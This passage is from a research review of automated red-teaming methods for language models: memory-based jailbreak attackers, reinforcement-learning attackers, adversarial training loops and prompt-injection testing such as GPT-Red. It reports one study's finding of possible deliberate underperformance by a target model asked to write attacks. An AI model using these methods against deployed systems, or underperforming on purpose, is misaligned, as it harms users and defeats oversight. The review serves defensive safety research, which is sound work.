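| No store of successes | 58.6% | 3.6 |
| No retrieval | 48.5% | 3.9 |

Retrieving past attempts adds 23 points. Seeing the attempts in any form, even as raw logs, accounts for 13 of these, and summarising them accounts for the rest. Failed attempts contribute 6.5 points, about half as much as successful ones.

With 400 goals and five targets, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain these gaps. But the goals in a run aren't independent, because the attacker can reuse a lucky early find on hundreds of later goals. Measuring how much the results vary would take several runs of each version, and the paper reports only one figure for each.

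The evidence for AutoDAN-Turbo is less direct. Its success rate averaged 57.7% across eight targets, compared with 33.1% for the best rival, but the two methods differ in more than their memory. The test also used the same 400 requests that AutoDAN-Turbo had practised on for five rounds. That practice probably explains little of the result, since Liu, Li and colleagues found that the success rate fell by less than 4% on requests from other datasets.

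### Who should explain a failure

In all three systems, a separate model or program sees the prompt, the response and the score, and has to work out why an attempt failed. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether the target itself can do better. It splits the work into criticism, which explains why an attempt failed, and proposal, which turns the explanation into a new attempt.

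The targets were AI agents that carry out tasks in simulated workplaces. Some attacks gave the agent a harmful instruction directly, and others hid one in data that the agent would read. The judge checked whether the harmful change had occurred in the simulated system, which is stronger evidence than a model's assessment of a response.

| Criticism | Proposal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outside model | Outside model | 57.3% |
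| Target | Outside model | 63.2% |
| Target | Target | 46.2% |

The target explains its failures better because it has the episode in its context, including the tools it called and sometimes its reasoning. Removing the reasoning lowered the success rate of later attacks by 6 to 17 points. The target's criticism also helped more with hidden instructions (7.4 points) than with direct ones (2.9), which makes sense if failures that depend on tools and outside data are harder to diagnose from a transcript.

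The target is poor at proposing attacks partly because it refuses. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8% when it had to write the next attack. Refusal doesn't explain everything, since one version of GPT-5.1 refused on only 3.6% of tasks, yet its success rate on direct attacks fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. The researchers say this is consistent with deliberate underperformance but don't claim to know the cause.

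In a smaller test on GPT-5.5, results in all four settings were again best when the target criticized and an outside model proposed. The penalty for letting the target propose was much smaller for direct attacks, at 2 to 4 points.

I would treat the 5.9-point gain from the target's criticism as promising but provisional. The paper omits the number of tasks and the attack budget behind its totals, and its detailed tables list the same results for direct attacks in two domains, so at least one set must be wrong. Kang and colleagues also studied learning within single tasks, without carrying memory between them. Still, the result suggests that a store of failures like ASTRA's could be improved by having the target write the explanations. A developer testing its own agent could do this easily, but an outside tester may not have access to the agent's reasoning.

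### Memory compared with fine-tuning

Mehrabi and colleagues describe in-context learning as lighter than fine-tuning, but they don't compare the two on the same record. Perez and colleagues came close to making that comparison, but neither method had a clearly higher success rate, so the choice has to rest mainly on practical differences.

A memory of past attempts needs no training run, and it works with an attacker model that the team can only reach through a company's interface. But filling the memory takes many model calls. Zhou and colleagues put the number needed to build AutoDAN-Turbo's library at 60,000. With the library built, AutoDAN-Turbo needed 6.7 queries per success, compared with 52.6 for PAIR, which has no library. At a saving of about 46 queries per success, it would take some 1,300 successes to make up for the calls used to build the library, though this estimate is rough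 because the two papers count queries differently. AutoRedTeamer needed only 82 calls to set up, but it borrowed attacks that other researchers had already worked to discover.

The attacker also has to read the retrieved entries before every attempt, which a fine-tuned model doesn't have to do. This matters less if the entries reduce the number of attempts needed. AutoRedTeamer used 19,000 tokens with its memory and 26,000 without it.

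**Speed of updating.** A new entry in the memory can affect the next attempt, while new results change a fine-tuned attacker only after another round of training. If a developer fixes the weakness that family A exploits, the team can delete that family's entries from the memory in seconds.

People can read a memory of past attempts and add to it. Liu, Li and colleagues added seven human-designed strategies to AutoDAN-Turbo. With Llama 3 70B attacking GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate rose from 88.5% to 90.2% when they added the strategies at the start, and to 93.4% when they added them after the system had stopped finding new ones.

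A team can also give the same text to a different attacker model, though the new model may succeed less often with it. GLM-4.5 succeeded on 86% of goals against Gemini 2.5 Flash using a library it had built. With the same library, GPT-4o succeeded on 89% and Gemini 2.0 Flash on only 60%.

A record of 10,000 attempts at 500 tokens each would take 5 million tokens, far too many for the attacker model to read before writing each prompt, so it sees only the few entries that the program retrieves. More entries help up to a point. In ASTRA, the success rate against GPT-4o rose from 61% with no entries to 94% with 9, and stayed about the same with 12 or 15.

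An attacker model that sees only nine past attempts cannot detect a pattern that emerges only over hundreds. If one family of attacks works 3% of the time and another works 2%, the model has almost no chance of noticing the difference. Fine-tuning can use every attempt. Running statistics like AutoRedTeamer's can too, if someone has decided in advance what to count.

### How retrieval narrows the search

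Retrieval tends to favour whatever worked first. The attacker model sees an early success as an example and writes something similar, and each new success makes that kind of prompt more common in the memory. Kinds of prompts that nobody has tried aren't in the memory, so they can't be retrieved.

A store of failures can make this worse. A tactic that works 30% of the time would be excellent against a well-defended target, but its first attempt fails 70% of the time. If a program then stores the tactic as one to avoid, and the attacker model follows that advice, it never retries the tactic and the entry is never corrected. ASTRA reduces the risk by storing near misses separately, but it still sorts each attempt by a single score. A running success rate is safer because it records whether a tactic has failed once or fifty times.

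Choosing entries by their largest past gain also favors those whose gains came from luck or a lenient judge. Zhou and colleagues knew that the success rates in their system's memory might not hold for all requests, so they retested the best combinations on the whole benchmark.

As AutoRedTeamer's memory filled up, the system shifted, as intended, towards attacks that were effective and needed few resources. It still used a range of attacks at the end. A team that wants new kinds of jailbreak could reserve some attempts for an attacker model that is given no past attempts, or limit how many retrieved entries may come from one family.

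### How a wrong verdict spreads

In the earlier example of a well-defended target, 49 of the 67 successes the judge recorded were false. If a program picked three of the 67 at random as examples, there would be a 98% chance of showing the attacker at least one prompt that had never worked, which the attacker would then imitate.

The judge's systematic errors can do more harm than its random ones. Suppose it misses 10% of successes and flags 5% of failures as successes, at random. If imitations of a real success work half the time, each has a 47.5% chance of entering the memory as another success. Imitations of a false success that never work have only a 5% chance, so real successes soon outnumber them. But if those imitations always draw a kind of response that the judge misreads every time, they all enter the memory, and false successes accumulate about twice as fast as real ones.

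Mehrabi and colleagues tested the milder case by flipping verdicts at random. Their scoring rule remained the most successful, at 89.0% with 5% of verdicts flipped and 77.6% with 20% flipped. These rates seem to include the flipped verdicts, in which case even an attack that always worked would score only 80% with 20% flipped. The test suggests that random errors do little damage, but it did not cover a judge that repeats the same mistake.

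Missing a successful jailbreak also misleads later attempts. A system like ASTRA would save the prompt as a failure, with a plausible explanation of why it failed, and the attacker would then avoid a prompt that worked.

A memory is easier to repair than a fine-tuned attacker if each entry links to the attempt it came from and to the entries the attacker had been shown at the time. When a person corrects a verdict, the team can use these links to delete the affected entry and recheck all later entries it influenced, directly or indirectly. Removing a bad example's influence from a fine-tuned attacker usually requires retraining.

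## Starting reinforcement learning from past successes

A strategy memory leaves the attacker model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on the results of its own attempts. The attacker learns only from differences in reward, so it learns nothing if every attempt fails. A record of past successes can then provide a better starting point.

### When nearly every attempt fails

Many recent attackers train with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The attacker writes several prompts for the same goal, the target responds to each, and the judge's verdicts become the rewards. GRPO then makes prompts that scored above the group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. If all the prompts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the attacker learns nothing.

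Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each of K prompts succeeds with probability s, then

P(informative group) = 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With six prompts per group, this gives:

| Success rate per prompt | Informative groups |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 11% |
| 20% | 74% |
| 50% | 97% |

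An attacker that starts with a 0.01% success rate learns something from about one group in 1,700. If fine-tuning on recorded successes raised that rate to 2%, the attacker would learn from about 190 times as many groups.

Yin and colleagues ran into the problem when training attackers to hide malicious instructions in data that an AI agent reads. Their attacker never succeeded when trained directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra. They got it started by training it on an easier target first, but the results depended heavily on which target they chose. An attacker trained on GPT-5-nano and then Luna succeeded on 87.5% of test cases against Luna within ten attempts, compared with 1.4% when the first target was GPT-4o-mini.

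Before each stage, they freeze the attacker and measure its success rate against the next target. If the rate is zero, they choose an easier target. A team that has fine-tuned an attacker on past red-teaming results can run the same check before starting reinforcement learning.

### Why the starting model matters

The usual training objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, partly to stop the attacker from producing gibberish. If p_start(x) is the probability that the starting model writes prompt x, and p(x) is the probability after training, the objective is to maximise

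E[R(x)] − b × KL(p ‖ p_start)

Here E[R(x)] is the average reward, b sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the average of log(p(x) / p_start(x)) over the prompts that the trained attacker writes. KL is zero when the two models are identical and is otherwise positive. The best possible attacker under this objective is

p*(x) = p_start(x) exp(R(x)/b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, put p* into the objective, which then becomes

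b log Z − b × KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is never above zero. The maximum therefore comes when p equals p*.

Two prompts with the same reward have the same probability ratio in p* as in the starting model, whatever the value of b. Suppose 1 in 100 of the starting model's prompts come from family A and 1 in a million from family B. Prompts from both families always succeed and get a reward of 1, while all others fail and get 0. With b = 0.1, the probability of each successful prompt relative to the failing ones grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The best attacker would write prompts from family A 99.5% of the time and from family B 0.01%, although the two work equally well.

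Actual training would probably do worse than this, because the attacker has to write a prompt from family B before it can get a reward for one. In 100,000 attempts, the starting model would write about 1,000 prompts from family A but have only a 10% chance of writing even one from family B. Once the attacker has learned to use family A every time, a prompt from family B earns no more than the rest of its group, so GRPO doesn't make it more common.

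Fine-tuning on a record that includes family B changes p_start. If it raised each family to 5% of the attacker's prompts, they would have equal shares in p* too. A few examples of a rare family may therefore help more at this stage than hundreds of a common one.

The penalty also controls how much the attacker narrows. Take the earlier example of four equally common families with success rates of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and use the success rate as the reward:

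| Penalty strength b | Family A | Family B | Family C | Family D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57% | 21% | 13% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 11% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The first reinforcement-learning attacker, built by Perez and colleagues, narrowed in the same way as they weakened the penalty.

### What the first examples should teach

An attacker can fail, whatever tactic it chooses, because it refuses to attack or because the program can't extract a prompt from its output. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which trains attackers for conversations of several turns, therefore begins with fine-tuning to loosen the attacker's own safety training and teach it the required output format.

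*PsychJail* (2026) fine-tunes its attacker to teach it the format, and deliberately avoids teaching it which tactics succeed. The attacker picks from a catalogue of persuasion techniques. The training set includes any demonstration that a program can read and that uses a technique from the catalogue, whether or not the attack worked. The reasoning is that models differ in what persuades them, so training on successes would favour certain tactics before reinforcement learning had tested them on the new target. The formula for p* supports this concern, since any preference in the starting model carries over to p*. But an attacker that has learned only the format will get almost no reward if every tactic in the catalogue almost always fails.

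A team can also begin with a more capable model, as OpenAI did when it initialised *GPT-Red* (2026) with the weights of GPT-5.5.

### Training with and without jailbreak examples

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, ran the closest test of whether prior examples help. They trained two attackers from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One, Jailbreak-R1, first trained on 2,000 jailbreak examples, while the other, Jailbreak-R1-Zero, skipped that step but otherwise had the same training.

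The examples came from the WildTeaming collection. The researchers removed very long prompts and those that no longer matched their harmful purpose, then used clustering to select 2,000 varied prompts. The Qwen model wrote an imitation of each one for a new goal, along with the plan behind it. None of these steps tested whether the imitations worked, so the examples reflected general knowledge of jailbreaks more than past success against a particular target.

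Reinforcement learning then had two stages. In the first, the attacker earned rewards for keeping to the goal and for writing prompts unlike the others in the group. In the second, a success earned 1 point plus a bonus for variety, and a failure earned nothing.

The table shows success rates on HarmBench requests and a diversity score that combines wording and meaning:

| Target | Success, no examples | Success, with examples | Diversity, no examples | Diversity, with examples |
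|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.0% | 76.5% | 0.869 | 0.978 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5% | 62.0% | 0.863 | 0.987 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.0% | 65.5% | 0.862 | 0.970 |
| Vicuna 7B | 91.5% | 89.5% | 0.871 | 0.968 |
| Claude 3.5 | 31.0% | 36.0% | 0.837 | 0.983 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 30.5% | 47.0% | 0.870 | 0.987 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.0% | 87.5% | 0.861 | 0.974 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.0% | 58.5% | 0.882 | 0.956 |

The examples raised the average success rate from 56% to 65% and increased diversity on every target. The attacker without examples succeeded more often only on Vicuna, the easiest target. All the success rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test of 200 goals. With so few goals, chance could easily produce the gaps of about five points or less on Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and Claude. The larger gaps are more convincing, but all eight rows come from one pair of attackers, and the paper doesn't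 report repeating the training.

The attacker without examples needed fewer attempts per successful jailbreak (1.72 compared with 2.05), but it may not have been more efficient. If the average covers only the goals on which an attacker succeeded, an attacker that also succeeded on harder goals would have a higher average.

The comparison also can't show how much knowing past jailbreaks helps by itself, because the examples taught the attacker to plan as well. Guo and colleagues found that planning before writing a prompt helped only after this fine-tuning.

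Learning from past examples didn't solve the shortage of rewards by itself. When the researchers then trained the attacker against the normal target, its rewards didn't rise steadily. They therefore made three weakened versions of the target by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful answers for different lengths of time. The attacker's rewards rose steadily when it trained against these versions from weakest to strongest.

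### Fine-tuning again on what the attacker found

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) reverse the order of the stages in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*. They first use reinforcement learning to build a record of attack prompts, then fine-tune on that record.

Their first stage uses a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a method that aims to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. The attacker should write a prompt with twice the reward twice as often, instead of settling on the best one. The reward is

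R(x) = exp(T(x)/β) × p_start(x)^(1/γ)

where T(x) is the average logarithm of the judge's probability that the response is toxic. The constants β and γ set how strongly the reward favours toxic responses and natural-sounding prompts. With γ = 1, this has the same form as p*. The practical difference is in the training, which minimises

loss = [log Z + log p(x) − log R(x)]²

The loss is zero for every prompt only when the attacker writes each prompt x with probability p(x) = R(x)/Z. If the attacker writes a successful prompt too often, training makes that prompt less probable, which ordinary reinforcement learning would not do. The program can also calculate this loss for any prompt, including one the attacker wrote long ago, so about half of the training examples come from a store of earlier attempts.

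Choosing β and γ is difficult. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts that were almost equally good at drawing toxic responses. The starting model assigned one of them a much higher probability, and the logarithm of its total reward was about 57 higher than that of the next. An attacker that wrote prompts in proportion to their rewards would write this one roughly e⁵⁷ times as often as the next, and would in effect never write the other two. If toxicity is given more weight, the attacker instead tends to find odd text that the judge wrongly scores highly.

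The second stage doesn't require this balancing. The researchers keep every prompt from the first stage that meets minimum scores for toxicity and naturalness, then fine-tune the original model on these prompts. All the prompts have equal weight, so one that barely passes counts as much as one with a very high reward. They include prompts that the attacker found early and later stopped writing. Restarting from the original model also undoes any loss of variety that the first stage trained into the attacker.

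This stage took less than 5% of the total training time. The researchers report that the full method found more varied and effective prompts than the other methods they tried on five target models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. Equal weights still leave some imbalance, because a family with more stored prompts takes up more of the training.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that GFlowNet training is unstable and can itself collapse onto a few prompts, especially when the judge's scores are noisy. This is partly because the program has to estimate Z during training. The paper's method avoids that estimate by comparing prompts in pairs. At the optimum, p(x)/R(x) is the same for every prompt, so the program can train the attacker to make the ratios for each pair equal without knowing Z.

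### Starting without a record

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) creates its first record from written safety policies. It gives the attacker a description of one kind of prohibited content, with no human-designed tactics, and asks for thousands of prompts. A small stand-in model, such as Llama 3 8B, responds to each prompt five times, and the prompt's score is the number of responses the judge marks as harmful.

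Only prompts that succeed in 5 out of 5 attempts count as successful jailbreaks. A prompt that works 90% of the time passes this filter 59% of the time, and one that works half the time passes 3% of the time. The filter should also remove most random false successes, though not systematic ones.

The team then fine-tunes the attacker with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse prompts. For each policy, they use the highest-scoring prompts as preferred examples and a random selection of the rest as rejected ones. Taking 2,000 of each often worked best. Because the method ranks prompts, it can use those that worked once or twice in five tries when perfect scores are rare. A program repeatedly finds the two most similar examples and deletes one, to keep the attacker from relying on the most common tactic.

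*Jailbreak-Zero* reports success rates on HarmBench of 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 for its version without fine-tuning. That version succeeds by generating a very large number of candidate prompts, so these rates don't measure how much training on the results adds.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) also starts without recorded jailbreaks. The attacker, built at NVIDIA from Qwen3-8B, is meant to accept any goal written in ordinary language, including security problems that most safety classifiers don't cover. For each goal, a larger model writes specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a rubric for judging the response. Combining the examples and disguises gave 36,220 training tasks.

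The untrained attacker succeeded on 34% of tasks from the training goals. If all the tasks were equally hard, 87% of groups of five attempts would be informative, so there was little need for a warm start. GRPO raised the success rate to 85%.

The same attacker improved much less on goals left out of training, from 20.9% to 29.4%. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8%, but the researchers had not selected it as their best model before the test. A language model with a rubric scored the familiar goals, while mostly pattern-matching programs scored the unseen ones. On some unseen goals, every attacker scored zero because the generated tasks no longer matched what the program checked for.

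Three passes over the training tasks gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some unseen goals peaked earlier. Each result comes from a single training run, so the gain on unseen goals is encouraging but uncertain.

### Rewarding variety

Even with a good starting point, reinforcement learning can still narrow the range of attacks. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) added rewards for variety. They also took a public Anthropic dataset of people's attempts to get unsafe responses and had a language model turn each attempt into a goal and a test for success. The old attempts rarely worked on the target, GPT-4 Turbo, but they covered a wide range of subjects.

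The attacker makes several attempts in a row at each goal and sees its earlier ones. After the first, each new prompt earns a diversity reward:

R_div = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

Comparing prompts by their ordinary embeddings would count one trick applied to two subjects as two different attacks. The researchers therefore subtract the part of each embedding that lies in the directions spanned by the goals, and treat what remains as style. For example, if the horizontal direction in a two-dimensional embedding represents the subject and the vertical direction represents the style, prompts at (3, 1) and (−2, 1) point in very different directions, with a cosine distance of 1.71. Removing the horizontal part turns both into (0, 1), so their distance becomes zero.

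The final reward multiplies the scores for success, variety, length and similarity to an example attack for the goal. (The last applies only to the first attempt, where it stops attacks on different goals from becoming alike.) The researchers trained each method three times and measured success with OpenAI's moderation classifier:

| Method | Success rate | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| One example, no training | 1% | 0.67 |
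| Reinforcement learning, success reward only | 96% ± 5 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Curiosity-driven reward | 69% ± 42 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Separate goals, single attempt | 89% ± 5 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% ± 9 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
| Several attempts, style reward | 79% ± 13 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

The trained attackers were most varied with the style reward, but somewhat less successful. These success rates count any unsafe response. When the response had to meet the given goal, the single-attempt version succeeded 15% of the time and the versions with several attempts only 3%. The attackers had mostly learned to satisfy the moderation classifier, which supplied half of the success reward, and to ignore the goal. The method therefore produced varied ways of getting some unsafe output, which is less useful to a team that wants to test specific risks. Results also varied widely between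 runs, which is a reason for caution about single-run results such as those for Jailbreak-R1.

The advantage of multiplying the rewards is that a prompt that adds variety but fails completely earns nothing. Padmakumar and colleagues instead added a diversity reward to the success reward, based on how much a prompt differed from a fixed set of attacks by the untrained model. In one setting, success fell slightly on familiar goals but rose on unseen ones, and the successful prompts became more varied. When they added the same reward to their best training set-up, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals.

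The researchers couldn't explain the collapse. One possibility is that the attacker could earn more by being different than by succeeding. Their appendix lists a reward of 0.2 for success in these runs, so a failed prompt with a diversity score of 0.9 would earn more than a successful one with a diversity score of 0.3 (0.5 in total). This can't be the whole explanation, because the run that went well used the same rewards. The researchers lacked the computing time to try other reward weights.

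Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, attribute the loss of variety to what they call strategy collapse, in which attackers that learn from feedback keep returning to strategies that have earned high rewards. To prevent this, they separate choosing a strategy from writing the prompt. One module represents 100 known strategies as directions in a language model's internal activations and combines them at random to generate new ones. A second model is trained with GRPO to write an effective prompt for a given strategy and goal. Rewards improve the writing without changing which strategies the first module proposes.

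Among 500 strategies from each system, the average pairwise distance was 0.51 for STAR and 0.32 for AutoDAN-Turbo, the strategy memory described earlier. These distances are between descriptions of strategies, so the resulting prompts may not differ as much.

The same study gives some evidence that training the writer works better than showing it examples. Against Llama 2 7B, the trained writer succeeded on 77% of 100 test questions, compared with 41% for the same model when given several successful examples and 30% when given none. Training also did best against the other six targets.

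Refining STAR's strategies with a search that keeps whatever succeeds raised the success rate but made the strategies less varied. Starting with fewer known strategies also reduced variety. With 20 instead of 100, the average distance between new strategies fell from 0.50 to 0.18. The success rate barely changed, from 77% to 76%, so tracking it alone would have missed the loss of variety.

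## What happens when the target model changes

The methods described so far learn from results against a particular target model, but developers keep changing their models. They retrain them, often on the prompts that a red team has just reported, and add or adjust filters. They also release new models, which a red team must then test using results from the old ones.

New filters can make a record of past attacks obsolete even if the underlying model stays the same. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes filters that people attacked for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that consistently gets detailed answers to all the test's questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack that worked before a developer installed such filters is weak evidence about the protected system. Filters can also differ between models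 from the same company. Anthropic set a larger safety margin for Claude Fable 5 than for its other models, and warns that its classifiers may change over time, so it helps to date every entry in a record.

A team can check how outdated its record is by resending a random sample of the prompts that used to work. If 30 of them all fail, the share that still works is probably below 10%, because a share of 10% would produce 30 failures in a row only about 4% of the time. It makes sense to sample each family separately, because three quarters of the successes in the earlier example came from family A, and a simple random sample of 30 would include only seven or eight prompts from all the other families combined. Recorded failures can also go out of date, since retraining may introduce new weaknesses.

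### Training the target and the attacker in turn

If the target is going to change anyway, a developer can alternate between training the target and training the attacker. After the attacker finds prompts that work, the developer trains the target on safe responses to them, then trains the attacker on the prompts that still work.

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) was an early version of this loop, built at Meta. The attacker and the target both started as LLaMA 65B with ordinary instruction training, and the attacker also had about 1,700 prompts written by people to imitate. In each round, the attacker read earlier successes and wrote similar prompts, then trained on the ones that drew unsafe responses. The target trained only on those of its own responses that one automated judge rated safe and another rated helpful.

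| Share of responses judged unsafe | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts written for the study | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's public test prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The attacker kept up with the target for two rounds and then fell behind. The researchers stopped after the fourth round because successful attacks had become too rare to train on, and they suggest bringing in people or other attack methods at that point.

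The safety judge that chose the training data also produced these scores. It recorded an 85% drop in unsafe responses on the study's own prompts, whereas human annotators recorded a drop of just over half, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The target did become safer, but it had also partly learned to produce responses that the judge would rate as safe. Helpfulness fell by 3–4% between the first and fourth rounds on the researchers' own test and barely changed on a public one.

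Ge and colleagues also attacked the target with GCG's meaningless suffixes. These drew the most harmful responses in the first round but became less effective once the target had trained on them. The suffixes don't look like ordinary text and always come at the end of a request, so a model can easily learn to recognise them.

Diao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEAS*, measured this ageing more directly. They used preference training for both models, and the target's pairs each held a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. Both started from Llama 3 8B without safety training. After three rounds, the researchers ran every version of the attacker against every version of the target:

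| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The original attacker's success rate fell from 55% to 3% as the target improved, but the final attacker succeeded against the final target 74% of the time. The final target gave unsafe responses to only 7% of the study's fixed set of test prompts, compared with 15.5% for GPT-4. A developer who relied only on the fixed test or an old attacker would have thought the model much safer than it was. The 74% may be somewhat inflated because the classifier that judged these attacks had also supplied the attacker's training labels.

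An attacker doesn't always catch up with its target. When Diao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, the final attacker succeeded on 57% of attempts against the original target but only 1.1% against the final one. They describe the two experiments as consistent, which is true of the target's progress, but the attacker's outcomes were opposite. Two base models are too few to tell which outcome is typical.

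Retraining the target model in rounds worked better than training it on all the data at once. A target trained once on the data from all three rounds gave unsafe responses to 27% of the test prompts, compared with 7% for the one trained in rounds.

The loop did not appear to harm the target's general ability. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation, rose from 7.1 to 7.4 out of 10, and its score on the harder Arena-Hard rose from 4.6 to 13.3. The Arena-Hard gain probably came from the ordinary instruction data mixed into every round rather than from the safety training, because a model trained on that data alone scored 13.4. The target wrongly refused harmless prompts that sound dangerous about as often as before.

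In TriPlay-RL, the system that penalizes prompts for resembling past successes, Tan and colleagues train the attacker, the target and the judge in turn. The target earns 1 point for a safe and useful response, 0 for a plain refusal and −1 for an unsafe response, so training favors safe, useful answers over refusals. Over ten rounds, the success rate of jailbreaks against the largest target fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on the public benchmark JailbreakBench, and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench. Scores on coding, science, mathematics and instruction-following tests changed by less than three percentage points, but none of those tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

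The attackers improved too. The largest attacker's success rate rose from 13% to 32% against a distilled DeepSeek model and from 60% to 90% against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. Both of these models were fixed, so the gains show that the attacker got stronger, but not whether it improved as fast as the target it was training against.

### Training against many targets at once

*GPT-Red*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, applies the same idea on a far larger scale. It mainly concerns prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions that conflict with what its developer or user wants. The text might be a web page or email that an AI agent opens during a task.

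In each training episode, a program picks a task, a defending model and a place where untrusted text could enter, such as one search result. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it based on the result and submits a final version. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach, and the attacker gets no reward for them. Otherwise, the attacker is rewarded if the final attack works. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so it would do poorly by refusing everything.

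With a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others. When many defenders resist different attacks, no single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to look for each one's weaknesses.

To compare models with human attackers, the researchers took scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios. They replaced the human competitors' attacks with ones written by models, and used GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did considerably better when it could query the defender first, and GPT-Red did best.

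Some of GPT-Red's advantage over people comes from being able to query the defender, which also helped the untrained model. Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 in the same test set-up better measures what the training added, and GPT-Red was still ahead when both made the same number of queries. In another comparison, the two models tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten unfamiliar scenarios, with three runs each. They progressed equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red solved harder ones. The paper cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

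### Reusing the prompts or reusing the attacker

When a red team moves to a new target, it can resend its old prompts or have its trained attacker write new ones. A prompt transfers if the same text works on the new target. An attacker transfers if its new prompts work there, which can happen even if all the old prompts fail.

OpenAI tested whether individual prompts transfer between models by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models. It then tried the attacks found for each model on the other eight, and many failed because the attacker had tailored them to one target. Transfer also depends on which model is stronger. Attacks collected during GPT-Red's main training run succeeded much more often when replayed on earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. Red-teaming results from a well-defended model are therefore likely to be more useful against a weaker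 one than the reverse.

The evidence on attackers is more encouraging. Diao and colleagues trained their attacker only against their own small target models, but three rounds of training raised its success rate from 16% to 66% against GPT-4 and from 6% to 57% against Llama 3 70B. The success rate rose only from 2.6% to 17.7% against Llama 3 8B, the safety-trained version of the base model they had used.

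Training can also make an attacker worse at moving between targets. Tan and colleagues compared four attackers, removing the loop (in which the target and judge also train), the diversity penalty, or both:

| How the attacker trained | Diversity of prompts | Success on Nemotron Nano 8B | Success on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop and diversity penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Loop only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
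| Diversity penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker with the best result on Nemotron had the worst on Llama, because it had settled on a few fixed templates that happened to suit the easier model. The bandit that concentrated on known successes had a similar weakness when it moved from Mistral to Llama 3. Tan and colleagues included Llama models among their extra training targets, so Llama 3.1 may not have been entirely unfamiliar. Even so, a team that tested only on Nemotron would have chosen the wrong attacker for Llama.

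An attacker that can query the new target can also correct a prompt that doesn't transfer. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, along with a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. This is only one system, but outside testers usually have similarly incomplete knowledge of the model and the software around it.

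### Why a random split overstates success

To test a generator or a success predictor, a team needs to set aside part of its attack record. Teams usually split the entries at random, with perhaps 80% for training and 20% for testing. This makes the test too easy because most test prompts closely resemble prompts in the training set.

If a family contains n prompts and the team assigns each one independently, the chance that a given test prompt has no relative in the training data is 0.2^(n − 1). That is 4% for a family of three and about one in two million for a family of ten. The test therefore measures how well the method handles new examples of attacks it was trained on, and provides almost no information about how it handles unfamiliar ones.

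Leaving whole attack families out of the training data avoids this problem, and it can make a large difference to the results, as it did for the probes that Kirch and colleagues tested. Some goals need to be left out too, because NVIDIA's general-purpose attacker improved far more on familiar goals than on new ones.

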